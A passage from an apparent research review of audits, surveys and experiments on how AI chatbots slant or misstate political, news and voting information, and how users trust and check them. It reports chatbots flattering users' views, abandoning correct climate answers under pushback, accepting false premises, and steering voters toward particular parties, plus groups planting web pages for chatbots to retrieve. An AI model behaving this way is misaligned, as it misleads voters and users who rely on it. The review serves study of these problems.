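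The method works because the researchers know whose opinions each voter holds. If 50 voters held the opinions of candidates from Venstre, a centre-right party, a good adviser would recommend Venstre to most of them and a neighbouring party to a few. But some models never named Venstre as the first choice for any voter, and the Conservative People's Party and the Denmark Democrats did no better. The Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance came up disproportionately often.

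A chatbot might have told a real voter with Venstre's opinions that Liberal Alliance suited them best. The voter would have had little reason to object, because that party is also on the right and wants lower taxes. Venstre's absence becomes obvious only when someone reads the advice to many voters together.

Brandl and colleagues also had the models answer political questions themselves, and their answers all placed them in the centre or on the left. Yet the three parties the models recommended too often are on the left, in the centre and on the right, so a model's own answers were a poor guide to its advice. The researchers tested only what the models had learned in training, so a chatbot that searched the web might have given better advice.

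### Changing the chatbot, the language, the wording and the date

In January 2026, researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and a research firm compared five chatbots in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They asked each chatbot 61 questions in each language, such as which party to vote for if housing is the main concern, for a total of 1,220 queries. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 35.8%. Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused more than 90% of the time.

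Answers to questions in Catalan mentioned 4.78 parties on average, compared with 3.82 in Spanish, and regional parties appeared more often in their own region's language. The team apparently asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation like that found by Kirsten and colleagues when they repeated their questions.

Wording can matter even more than the choice of chatbot. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a University of Waterloo study of policy dilemmas, such as whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration even though this would slightly reduce emissions savings. The researchers described each measure either as a new proposal or as an existing policy that someone might repeal. Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots favored the measure about 34% of the time when it was new and 70% when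 it already existed.

Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in those responses, so someone who asked two chatbots the same question would often have got answers that leaned the same way. The researchers found no strong sign of this bias in advice on home heating, where the chatbots recommended heat pumps 21% of the time.

Answers also change over time, so any audit can be out of date by the time it appears. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million responses. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes significant shifts that coincided with model updates and events in the campaign. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a more abrupt change around February 2, 2026, partway through that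 study, when Google's AI began replacing some written summaries with lists of links, and did so more often for questions about elections.

### Accuracy on the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately chatbots report recent events. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a date or a place. Six chatbots with web search answered every question, and 88.1% of the 12,600 answers were right.

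In a smaller test, the researchers gave four of the chatbots 100 English questions that each contained a false detail, such as a statistic attributed to the wrong organisation. The chatbots could choose an extra option saying there was not enough information to answer.

| Chatbot | Correct on the 2,100 questions | Correct when the question contained a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
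| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first column is good evidence that chatbots can inform people well about events only hours old. Developers have released newer models since. But the multiple-choice format made the task easier. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. They had no human comparison group, so the test can't show whether a person with a search engine would have done better.

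All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made Hindi sources harder to find. More than 70% of all errors came from retrieval, when the chatbot found either nothing useful or a page on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%.

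A reader who opened the cited page would not catch an error like this, because the page supports the answer. Citing sources more often also did not mean being more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one source in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro was right more often.

### Accuracy on voting rules

Local rules can be harder for chatbots than world news. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study by Dewey Square Group, which tested seven AI services on US voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

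Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, although OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In the February news test, Claude had been more accurate than GPT-5. The studies used different questions and probably different model versions, but the reversal suggests that a chatbot's good record on one subject is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

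ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 2,400 responses from six models about elections in ten US states, in English and Spanish, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It found that the models did worse in Spanish.

### What experts found missing

Multiple-choice tests can't measure omission or slant, because detecting them takes someone who knows what a good answer would have included. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used experts to assess answers on 30 country-topic pairs across 15 countries, such as the caste system in India and healthcare in Romania. One group of experts wrote a short description of each topic. Another group used it as a guide while scoring answers collected during 2025 from the free versions of eight chatbots.

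The experts gave scores from 1 to 5. Country averages for neutrality, meaning descriptive language that avoids taking sides, ranged from 3.75 to 4.69. Averages for balance, meaning fair coverage of the relevant sides and aspects, were lower for most countries, including Peru (3.38), France (3.50) and India (3.50).

According to the experts' notes, the chatbots' answers on Romanian healthcare described low spending and staff shortages but mostly left out the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases that dominate the news there. The answers on French secularism often mentioned arguments about headscarves without naming the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that restricted religious symbols and face coverings.

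These answers were neutral in tone but incomplete, which makes them hard for a newcomer to judge. A reader can recognize the restrained language without realizing that an important scandal is missing. Park and colleagues also found that people noticed omissions much less often than contradictions or inventions.

The scores have limits. A different panel might have judged balance differently. The researchers chose sensitive topics, so the averages don't describe answers to everyday questions. A one-paragraph answer also has to leave a lot out.

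### What political quizzes measure

Many audits of slant give chatbots a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test, in about September 2025, of five mainstream chatbots and two from conservative social media companies. The researchers used the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer.

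The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left. Gemini always refused to answer and a new version of Claude usually refused, but nearly all the others answered after one or two reminders to pick an option.

The results for individual chatbots show how little a quiz can establish. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier study, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, one of the conservative chatbots, gave conservative answers to almost every question but changed its answer on 42.5% of them when the researchers repeated them. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social media company, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but scored as liberal on both quizzes, so its citations would have misled a reader about its slant.

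Quizzes also test chatbots on questions that people rarely ask them, such as how strongly they agree with a statement about globalisation. People more often ask what a tariff does or which party suits them, and a model that leans left on a quiz may not lean the same way in those answers.

German results illustrate the gap between the opinions a chatbot expresses and the parties it recommends. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), GPT-4o's answers to a German voting quiz agreed most with the Left Party, at 80.7%, and with the far-right AfD only 26.9% of the time. A later audit of a different model, Gemini, found that it recommended the AfD too often and the Left Party hardly at all.

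### A chatbot as a voting guide

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) audited Gemini 3 Flash using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each person had given their position on taxes, immigration and climate change on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The model received only these numbers and recommended a party for each voter.

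Atkinson and Saproza compared the advice with a simple formula, similar to the ones behind online voting guides such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. For each issue, the formula multiplies the gap between the voter's position and the party's by the issue's importance to the voter, then adds up the results. If a voter is at 9 on immigration, a party is at 7 and the issue has the highest importance, 5, immigration adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the party's total. The formula recommends the party with the smallest total. The parties' positions came from a survey of experts.

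Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. If they had followed its advice, just over half of them would have voted for a party closer to their views on these issues than the one they chose, and about 12% for a party further away. For the rest, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, which matters because ordinary voting guides mostly attract people who already follow politics.

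Gemini's mistakes, however, favoured some parties over others. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and the Left Party to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP. Like the Danish voter told to choose Liberal Alliance, they would have been given a party from roughly the correct part of the political spectrum.

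No advice could score higher than the formula's, because the researchers also used distance on the three issues to score the advice. Voters have many other reasons for choosing a party. Gemini also received the voters' opinions as numbers, in files of 20 voters, which is unlike a normal conversation.

Results from other countries are less encouraging. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the civil liberties group Liberties, concludes that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini gave reliable guidance for Hungary's 2026 election.

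### Slant that serves an owner, a state or an outsider

A pattern of slant doesn't show who caused it, but asking who gains can help. Advertisers are one possibility, and the book experiment showed how well a chatbot can serve a sponsor that writes its instructions.

An owner can also change a chatbot to suit their opinions. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Brookings recounts that Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right.

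Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning (extra training), though editing the system prompt would change an answer faster. Suzgun and colleagues note that, of the leading chatbots they tested, only Grok and Claude had published default system prompts they could quote. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see a new instruction, but not a change in training.

An overall score may not reflect this kind of intervention. In the 15-country study, Grok had the highest average of the eight chatbots, 4.59 out of 5, in the year Musk was publicly correcting its opinions. The study's 30 topics did not include US politics, and an owner who cares about only a few questions can leave the chatbot's other answers unchanged.

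States can influence chatbots through law. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in early 2025, it declined to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, but they would find it much harder to recognise censorship in a fluent answer about modern Chinese history that skipped the protests.

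Audits on other subjects would not find this censorship. DeepSeek had the second-lowest average score in the 15-country study, 3.78, but the study did not cover China, so the score is not evidence of censorship. On the German voting quiz, a small model derived from DeepSeek leaned left, much as GPT-4o did.

Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot by publishing pages for it to retrieve, which requires no access to its training or instructions. ISD says its earlier research showed hostile groups doing this by exploiting "data voids", topics with little authoritative information. One well-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Researchers have found chatbots citing its pages. Planted pages may be the only ones a chatbot finds when asked about an obscure rumour, whereas a question about a well-covered event brings up many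 better sources. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that political strategists are also learning how to influence chatbots' answers.

### Answers that agree with the user

A chatbot can also slant an answer towards what the user already thinks. People tend to like being agreed with, so this may please the user, and it gives developers a commercial reason to allow it. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) tested for this slant by telling models that they were talking to a particular German politician. All the models moved towards the positions of that politician's party.

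A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may contain enough to infer a user's politics, even if the user never states them. Most audits can't detect this because they use new accounts or send questions directly to the model. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the November midterm elections. Software sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which setting had produced it.

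The researchers asked twice with each setting to separate the effect of memory from ordinary random variation. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Its sources and tone did not change noticeably, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

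Some individual ratings changed much more than the average. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, the answer was rated neutral (0) without memory and as pro-Democratic as possible (−3) with it. For an Ohio Republican worried about drug prices, the rating was −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Single answers vary by chance, so these examples don't prove that memory caused the whole difference. The results are preliminary, and AI judges may have slants of their own.

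Neither user could have noticed the effect from their own answer alone. Two neighbours who asked the same question and compared answers might have spotted a difference, but each would probably have found their own answer reasonable.

Chatbots can yield to users on facts as well as opinions. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises a November report from UNESCO and University College London. The researchers got correct answers about climate change from 15 models and then repeatedly disagreed with them. Every model eventually accepted some false claims, though not on every question. A user who tests a correct answer by objecting to it may therefore get a false one in return.

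In the test with false details, GPT-5 went along with the mistake in the question 64% of the time, without the user having to argue for it. Suzgun and colleagues think models accept the user's version of events and then look for information that fits it. A homeowner who asks "Why do heat pumps stop working below freezing?" risks getting an explanation of something that isn't true.

### Slant that nobody chose

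Owners and planted websites explain only some of the patterns that audits find. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the country's 2025 election. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the simulated voter believed, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*. The authority attributed this to how the systems work, not to deliberate manipulation, as Particle.news' *Dutch Regulator Warns Voters Off AI Chatbots* reports. The chatbots favoured parties at opposite ends of politics, which also makes a partisan plot unlikely.

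Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, looked for the cause of a similar pattern in Japan. During the February 2026 election campaign, they sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each voter had a sex and a place of residence, and most also stated an opinion on one issue.

All five models often advised voters with left-wing opinions to vote for the Japanese Communist Party. When a voter opposed changing the constitution, for example, the chance of that recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties held equally left-wing positions on that issue. Four of the five models almost never chose the Communists for voters who stated no opinion, so a general preference for the left doesn't explain the result.

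Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the text available to the models. The party's website is completely open and includes its own newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks like an ordinary news site, while many of Japan's major newspapers block AI companies' software from reading their pages. The slant could have arisen without anyone planning it, because the newspapers wanted to protect their work and the party wanted readers.

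This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. If the party's website were the main cause, the models that used it most should have favoured the party most. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42% of its answers, while a version of Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48%. Yet the constitutional question affected the Grok models most. The website was still Grok's second most cited source, so it may have contributed. A better test would be to block the site and see whether the recommendations changed.

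Slant affects the reader in the same way whether or not anyone intended it, but intention matters when deciding whom to blame and what to fix. A regulator could order a company to remove a biased instruction, but there is no such instruction when the slant comes from which newspapers the chatbot can access. Unplanned slant can also become deliberate, since the Japanese study gives parties a reason to publish their own newspapers.

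### Judging slant without an agreed measure of neutrality

One objection to these audits is that nobody agrees on what neutral means. Brookings accepts this and cites Stanford researchers who consider perfect political neutrality impossible, partly because even a moderate position is political. An answer that gives equal space to a scientific consensus and its few critics can count as balanced or misleading, depending on the standard. The expert scores and AI ratings of slant both depend on which standard is used.

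Some audits avoid most of the problem by testing for consistency, so the researchers don't have to decide which party or policy is best. The Danish researchers compared each recommendation with the voter's own opinions, the Waterloo team changed only whether a policy already existed, and the Princeton team switched memory on and off. But a consistency test can't show which of two different answers is better. It may be sensible to ask for stronger reasons before changing a policy than before keeping it, and Catalan speakers may want to hear more about Catalan parties.

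Another fair objection is that newspapers and search engines are slanted too. Digital Media Lab's *New Lab Report* analysed 928 articles about Denmark's 2026 election from 14 alternative news outlets. Left-leaning outlets wrote mainly about welfare, labour and power in parliament, while right-leaning ones more often wrote about borders and culture. Someone who read only one of these outlets would have had a one-sided picture of the campaign. Search results can also hide influence. In the book experiment, people using an ordinary search page rarely noticed the promoted titles.

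Readers can allow for a newspaper's slant more easily than a chatbot's, though. An outlet's lean is often well known, everyone who opens the same edition can read the same article, and critics can quote it. A chatbot's lean may depend on the country, the wording of the question and the user's past conversations, so knowing that a model "leans left" didn't help Germans predict which party Gemini would recommend. Readers can also easily find a newspaper with a different lean, whereas the Waterloo and Japanese results suggest that a second chatbot will often share the first one's lean.

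### From answers to votes

Audits measure what chatbots write and can't show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote as a result. The Danish and Japanese voters were invented, and the German voters had voted before Gemini produced its advice. Miyazaki and Hall say that they did not measure any effect on voting.

Even a large slant could have a small effect on an election. Suppose 5% of German voters asked a chatbot how to vote and a tenth of those followed its advice. If the chatbot wrongly recommended the AfD to 10 in every 100 people who asked, about one voter in 2,000 would follow that wrong advice. Some of those voters would have chosen the AfD anyway. The 10 in 100 is roughly the gap that Atkinson and Saproza found, but the other two figures are invented, and no audit of chatbot answers can measure them.

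## What users do and say: surveys and browsing records

Audits can't show what people do with an answer. In surveys, people report how often they use chatbots, whether they trust them and whether they open the sources. Browsing records are narrower in scope, but they suggest that people check sources less often than they say they do.

### Who uses chatbots for information

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The most common use was searching for information, reported by 42% of all adults and 86% of chatbot users. One adult in five asks chatbots for medical advice.

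Even more people, 60%, said they read the AI summaries above search results. Another 10% weren't sure, and some of them may have read summaries without recognising them. Pew asked about summaries again in August. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy adds that people may just be noticing them more. The news digest Plainspoke (2026) puts the share at 76% among adults under 30 and 33% among those 65 and older. People can come across a single answer this way without deciding to ask an AI.

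Use is growing in other countries too. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people now use chatbots and similar tools every week. The share who had used them to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026.

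News is a much less common use, but the figures depend heavily on the question. The table combines results from Gottfried and colleagues and from Simon with those from two other reports, both published in 2026. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* uses Pew's August survey, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* is a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report.

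| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February | They use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Haner | US adults, August | They get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Haner | US adults, August | They ever do, even rarely | 35% |
| Reuters Institute | People worldwide | They use chatbots for news weekly | 10% |
| Simon | People in six countries | They use AI for news | 9% |

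The jump from 13% to 35% in six months is probably due mostly to how the questions were worded. Someone who rarely gets news from a chatbot could easily answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but "rarely" when that is an option.

Only 1% of people worldwide told the Reuters Institute that chatbots were their main source of news. Among people who follow the news intensively, 18% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who get news just once a day. So most people who ask a chatbot about the news can compare its answer with other accounts. But the homeowner with the failing boiler doesn't get daily reporting on heat pumps. Simon also reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less, so for some of them AI is replacing search results.

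### Trust among users and non-users

In the Digital News Report, 20% of the public said they trusted news from chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users. Using chatbots could make people trust them more, or people who already trust chatbots could be more likely to use them.

The table applies the percentages to 1,000 people, assuming that "users" means the 10% who use chatbots for news each week. That assumption gives an overall trust level of 19.7%, which fits the published 20%.

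| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Everyone | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

Of the 197 people who trust chatbots, 44 (22%) use them, compared with 56 (7%) of the 803 who don't trust them. A survey would find this gap between users and non-users even if nobody's trust ever changed, as long as people who already trusted chatbots were about three times as likely to try them.

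Some evidence indicates that trust comes before use. The Reuters Institute suggests that trust affects whether people choose to use chatbots for news, because doing so is a deliberate step. In Pew's February survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, and another 30% as a minor one. People who try a chatbot, notice a mistake and give up also count as non-users, which further widens the gap in trust between users and non-users.

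Use may still create some trust. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people trusted AI more after a single conversation, even when the chatbot had misled them. To find out how much of the gap comes from use, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give access to a random half of a group.

Other surveys report much higher trust. Simon found that 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted its answers, as did 76% of those who asked for advice and 72% of those who used it for news. The news figure is far above the Digital News Report's 44%. The surveys covered different countries, and people may more readily trust answers they have received than "news from AI chatbots" in general. Plainspoke reports that 58% of Americans who have seen AI summaries trust them at least "some", a low threshold. Reported trust in AI therefore ranges from 20% to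 76%, depending on the survey.

People's trust in AI for health information may depend on what other help they have. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports higher trust among people without regular access to medical care, though the difference was small. These people have less opportunity to check an answer with a doctor, but they may also differ from other people in many other ways.

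### The 4% who often click through

The Digital News Report also asked people how often they click through to the original news sources. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% said they always or often do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

Some coverage turned this into a claim that chatbot users almost never open a source. PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* presents the 4% as a share of chatbot users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* correctly describes it as a share of all respondents, but under a heading that says almost nobody clicks through.

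The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Among those users, about 44% (4 divided by 9) say they always or often click through. Both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the Digital News Report, says in the Reuters Institute podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that the low figure largely reflects how few people use chatbots for news.

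The chapter also reports that 42% of users ask chatbots follow-up questions about the news and that 42% turn to chatbots for more depth or explanation. Neither figure measures clicking, and both are close to the estimate above only by coincidence.

The same correction changes the figures for individual countries. In South Korea, 8% of people said they often click through from chatbots and 14% use chatbots for news, which suggests that more than half of users click through often. In the UK, the figures are 1% and 4%, which suggests that about a quarter of users do, although rounding makes that estimate very rough.

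It is harder to say whether chatbot users click less than people who get news from search engines. The 19% for search is also a share of all respondents, so it needs the same correction. If half of respondents used search engines for news, 38% of those users would click often, slightly less than among chatbot users. If a third did, the figure would be 57%.

Wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking in all three groups, but chatbot users mentioned it less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%). Chatbot users were more likely than the other two groups to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. The Decoder reports 44% for checking facts and 43% for checking the source.

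This is encouraging because it suggests some people treat a chatbot's answer as something to check. But these people follow the news unusually closely, and the figures leave out anyone who never clicks. A third of chatbot news users also said they ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a source is. They might consider that checking too, but it gives them another answer from the system whose judgement is in question.

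### What browsing records show

Survey respondents can forget what they did or give the answer that makes them look careful, as the Reuters Institute acknowledges. Browsing records don't have these problems.

Pew published the best-known study of this kind in July 2025, Chapekis and Lieb's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. The study used browsing records that 900 US adults had agreed to share. The records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches from March 2025, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

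| | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session on that page | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The 1% is very hard to reconcile with four in ten people saying they often click. Even if "often" meant only one answer in four, the other six in ten never clicked, and everyone asked the same number of questions, the overall rate would be about 10%. People probably overstate how often they open sources, but the two studies also measured different things. The survey asked about news from chatbots, while the records covered every kind of Google search, including many that need no checking, such as looking up a shop's opening hours.

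The rate in the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, about 10% of replies, falls between the two.

Summaries may not account for all of the fall from 15% to 8%. Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it favours questions, which people may be able to settle without visiting another site. Google disputed the study, arguing that the searches studied were not representative. The records are from early 2025, and people see summaries more often now.

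The last column shows that people didn't open many links before summaries either. They clicked no ordinary result in 85% of visits to a page without a summary, although the list still showed them that other accounts existed.

A click is also an imperfect sign of checking. People may open a page to buy something or to read a longer version of the same claim, and they may check an answer without clicking, by asking a friend or comparing it with what they already know. Suzgun and colleagues found errors that a click would not have exposed, because the cited page supported the wrong answer.

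Chatbot companies have much larger records. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used AI models to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic without anyone reading them. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests about products to buy made up only about 2%. This confirms the growth that people report in surveys, but the study didn't measure whether users believed the replies. OpenAI can't see a user open a rival's website in another tab, and a user who leaves after one reply may have been satisfied or may have gone elsewhere to check.

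### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Survey questions about trust measure people's opinions of a chatbot in general, but people can rely on particular answers from a chatbot they say they don't trust. In the table of 1,000 people, 56 of the 100 who use chatbots for news don't say they trust it. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people said and what they did.

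People's reasons for using AI support the same conclusion. In the nine-country survey, 64% said they use it because it is faster and easier, and 56% because they can ask in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. If convenience is the main attraction, a loss of trust may not reduce use much. Someone who half-believes an answer about heat pumps may still act on it because checking would take an evening.

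Whether a user's trust is calibrated depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of cooking questions right and 65% of questions about local voting rules. A user who thinks it is right 80% of the time on both has the correct average, but trusts it too little on cooking and too much on voting. A survey with one overall rating can't detect this. Separate ratings for each subject can, but only if researchers also test the chatbot's accuracy on the questions that the person asks.

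Pew's August survey comes closer to measuring whether users notice errors. Haner reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. Plainspoke reads this as a sign that people don't simply trust what they read, which seems reasonable. But the figure doesn't show how many errors they catch. If a chatbot makes ten errors in a month, a reader who spots all ten and a reader who spots only the two most obvious might both answer "sometimes". Some readers may also be judging true reports inaccurate because they dislike them.

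Many of these people doubt their judgment. According to Plainspoke, 29% find it easy to tell what is true when they get news from chatbots, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure. Their caution is consistent with the experiments, in which people who rated themselves as knowledgeable were no better at spotting planted errors.

People who know more about AI seem to trust it slightly less. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, the full report on the nine-country survey, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) tested people's understanding of AI with true-or-false statements. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those who scored higher used and trusted AI a little less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. They may be better at avoiding wrong answers, or they may also be rejecting more correct ones. The survey can't show which, because it didn't test anyone on actual answers.

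### Whom people think an answer serves

In its published questions from February, Pew asked chatbot users how confident they are in using chatbots and whether chatbots help keep them informed. On the second question, 58% said chatbots help and 10% said they hurt. A slanted answer can also leave someone feeling well informed, so these figures are weak evidence about accuracy. None of the published questions covers whether users trust the answers, how often they check them or whose interests they think the answers serve. Pew put its question about distrust only to people who don't use chatbots.

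Pew found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But a person can distrust OpenAI and still assume that its chatbot's answer about boilers is impartial. The Reuters Institute chapter covers trust, clicking and reasons for clicking, but it too leaves out whom people think a chatbot is working for.

Simon and colleagues divide trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, or roughly whether someone is competent, means well and is honest. They found that people were pessimistic about politicians, governments, social media and news organisations using AI, mainly because they thought these groups were dishonest. The researchers applied these categories to whole sectors, not to the answers people read.

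The distinction matters most for steering. The homeowner might think an energy supplier's chatbot knows a lot about tariffs but also expect it to favour the supplier's own. A single question about trust would combine those two judgements into one number. A survey could instead show people an answer and ask who runs the chatbot, who might have paid to influence it and who would gain if they followed its advice. Now that ChatGPT carries advertisements, the survey could also ask its users whether they think advertisers can change what it writes. Researchers could then compare the replies with OpenAI's stated policy and with what auditors find.

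## Experiments that give users something to compare

In most experiments on detection, people judged one answer on its own. In a smaller number of experiments, they saw several answers to the same question or could consult other sources before deciding. These are the most direct tests of whether people miss a chatbot's faults because they have nothing to compare its answer with.

### Several answers from the same model

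The easiest way to get a second answer is to ask the same chatbot again. In an early experiment, researchers took passages that ChatGPT wrote in September 2023, edited them to match one another closely, and showed one, two or three of them to 252 people in the US and UK. Each passage said which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. Participants could not search for the answer. They then rated the AI's ability and answered three questions about the material, including which country was right.

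People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower. They scored about the same on the three questions, but better once the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. The researchers suggest that people with three passages followed the majority, and may have skimmed because there was more to read.

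The experiment also recorded how many people gave up their initial answer. When every passage named the same country, 54 of the 57 people who had initially answered differently switched to it. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but it didn't help them see when they should. They switched 71% of the time when the majority was right and 69% when it was wrong. The numbers are small and come from a single question, but they suggest that conflicting answers, such as "heat pump" from one reply and "new boiler" from the next, make a homeowner more cautious without showing them which reply to believe.

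In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, GPT-4's answers in three formats: one reply to a question, ten replies at once, and ten replies with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Questionnaires showed no significant differences in trust or mental effort between the formats, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

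The interviews were more informative. Several participants compared the replies with one another, and one said that varied answers showed the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another participant thought that varied replies made the system look more knowledgeable. Agreement reassured people, sometimes too much. One participant said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer was always the same.

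One of the questions was a puzzle that shows how agreement among replies can mislead a reader who picks the most common answer. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in the example that Swoopes and colleagues printed, eight of the ten replies opened by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest.

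*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well this kind of agreement predicts a correct answer. Students put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. On the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its usual answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so its consistency barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

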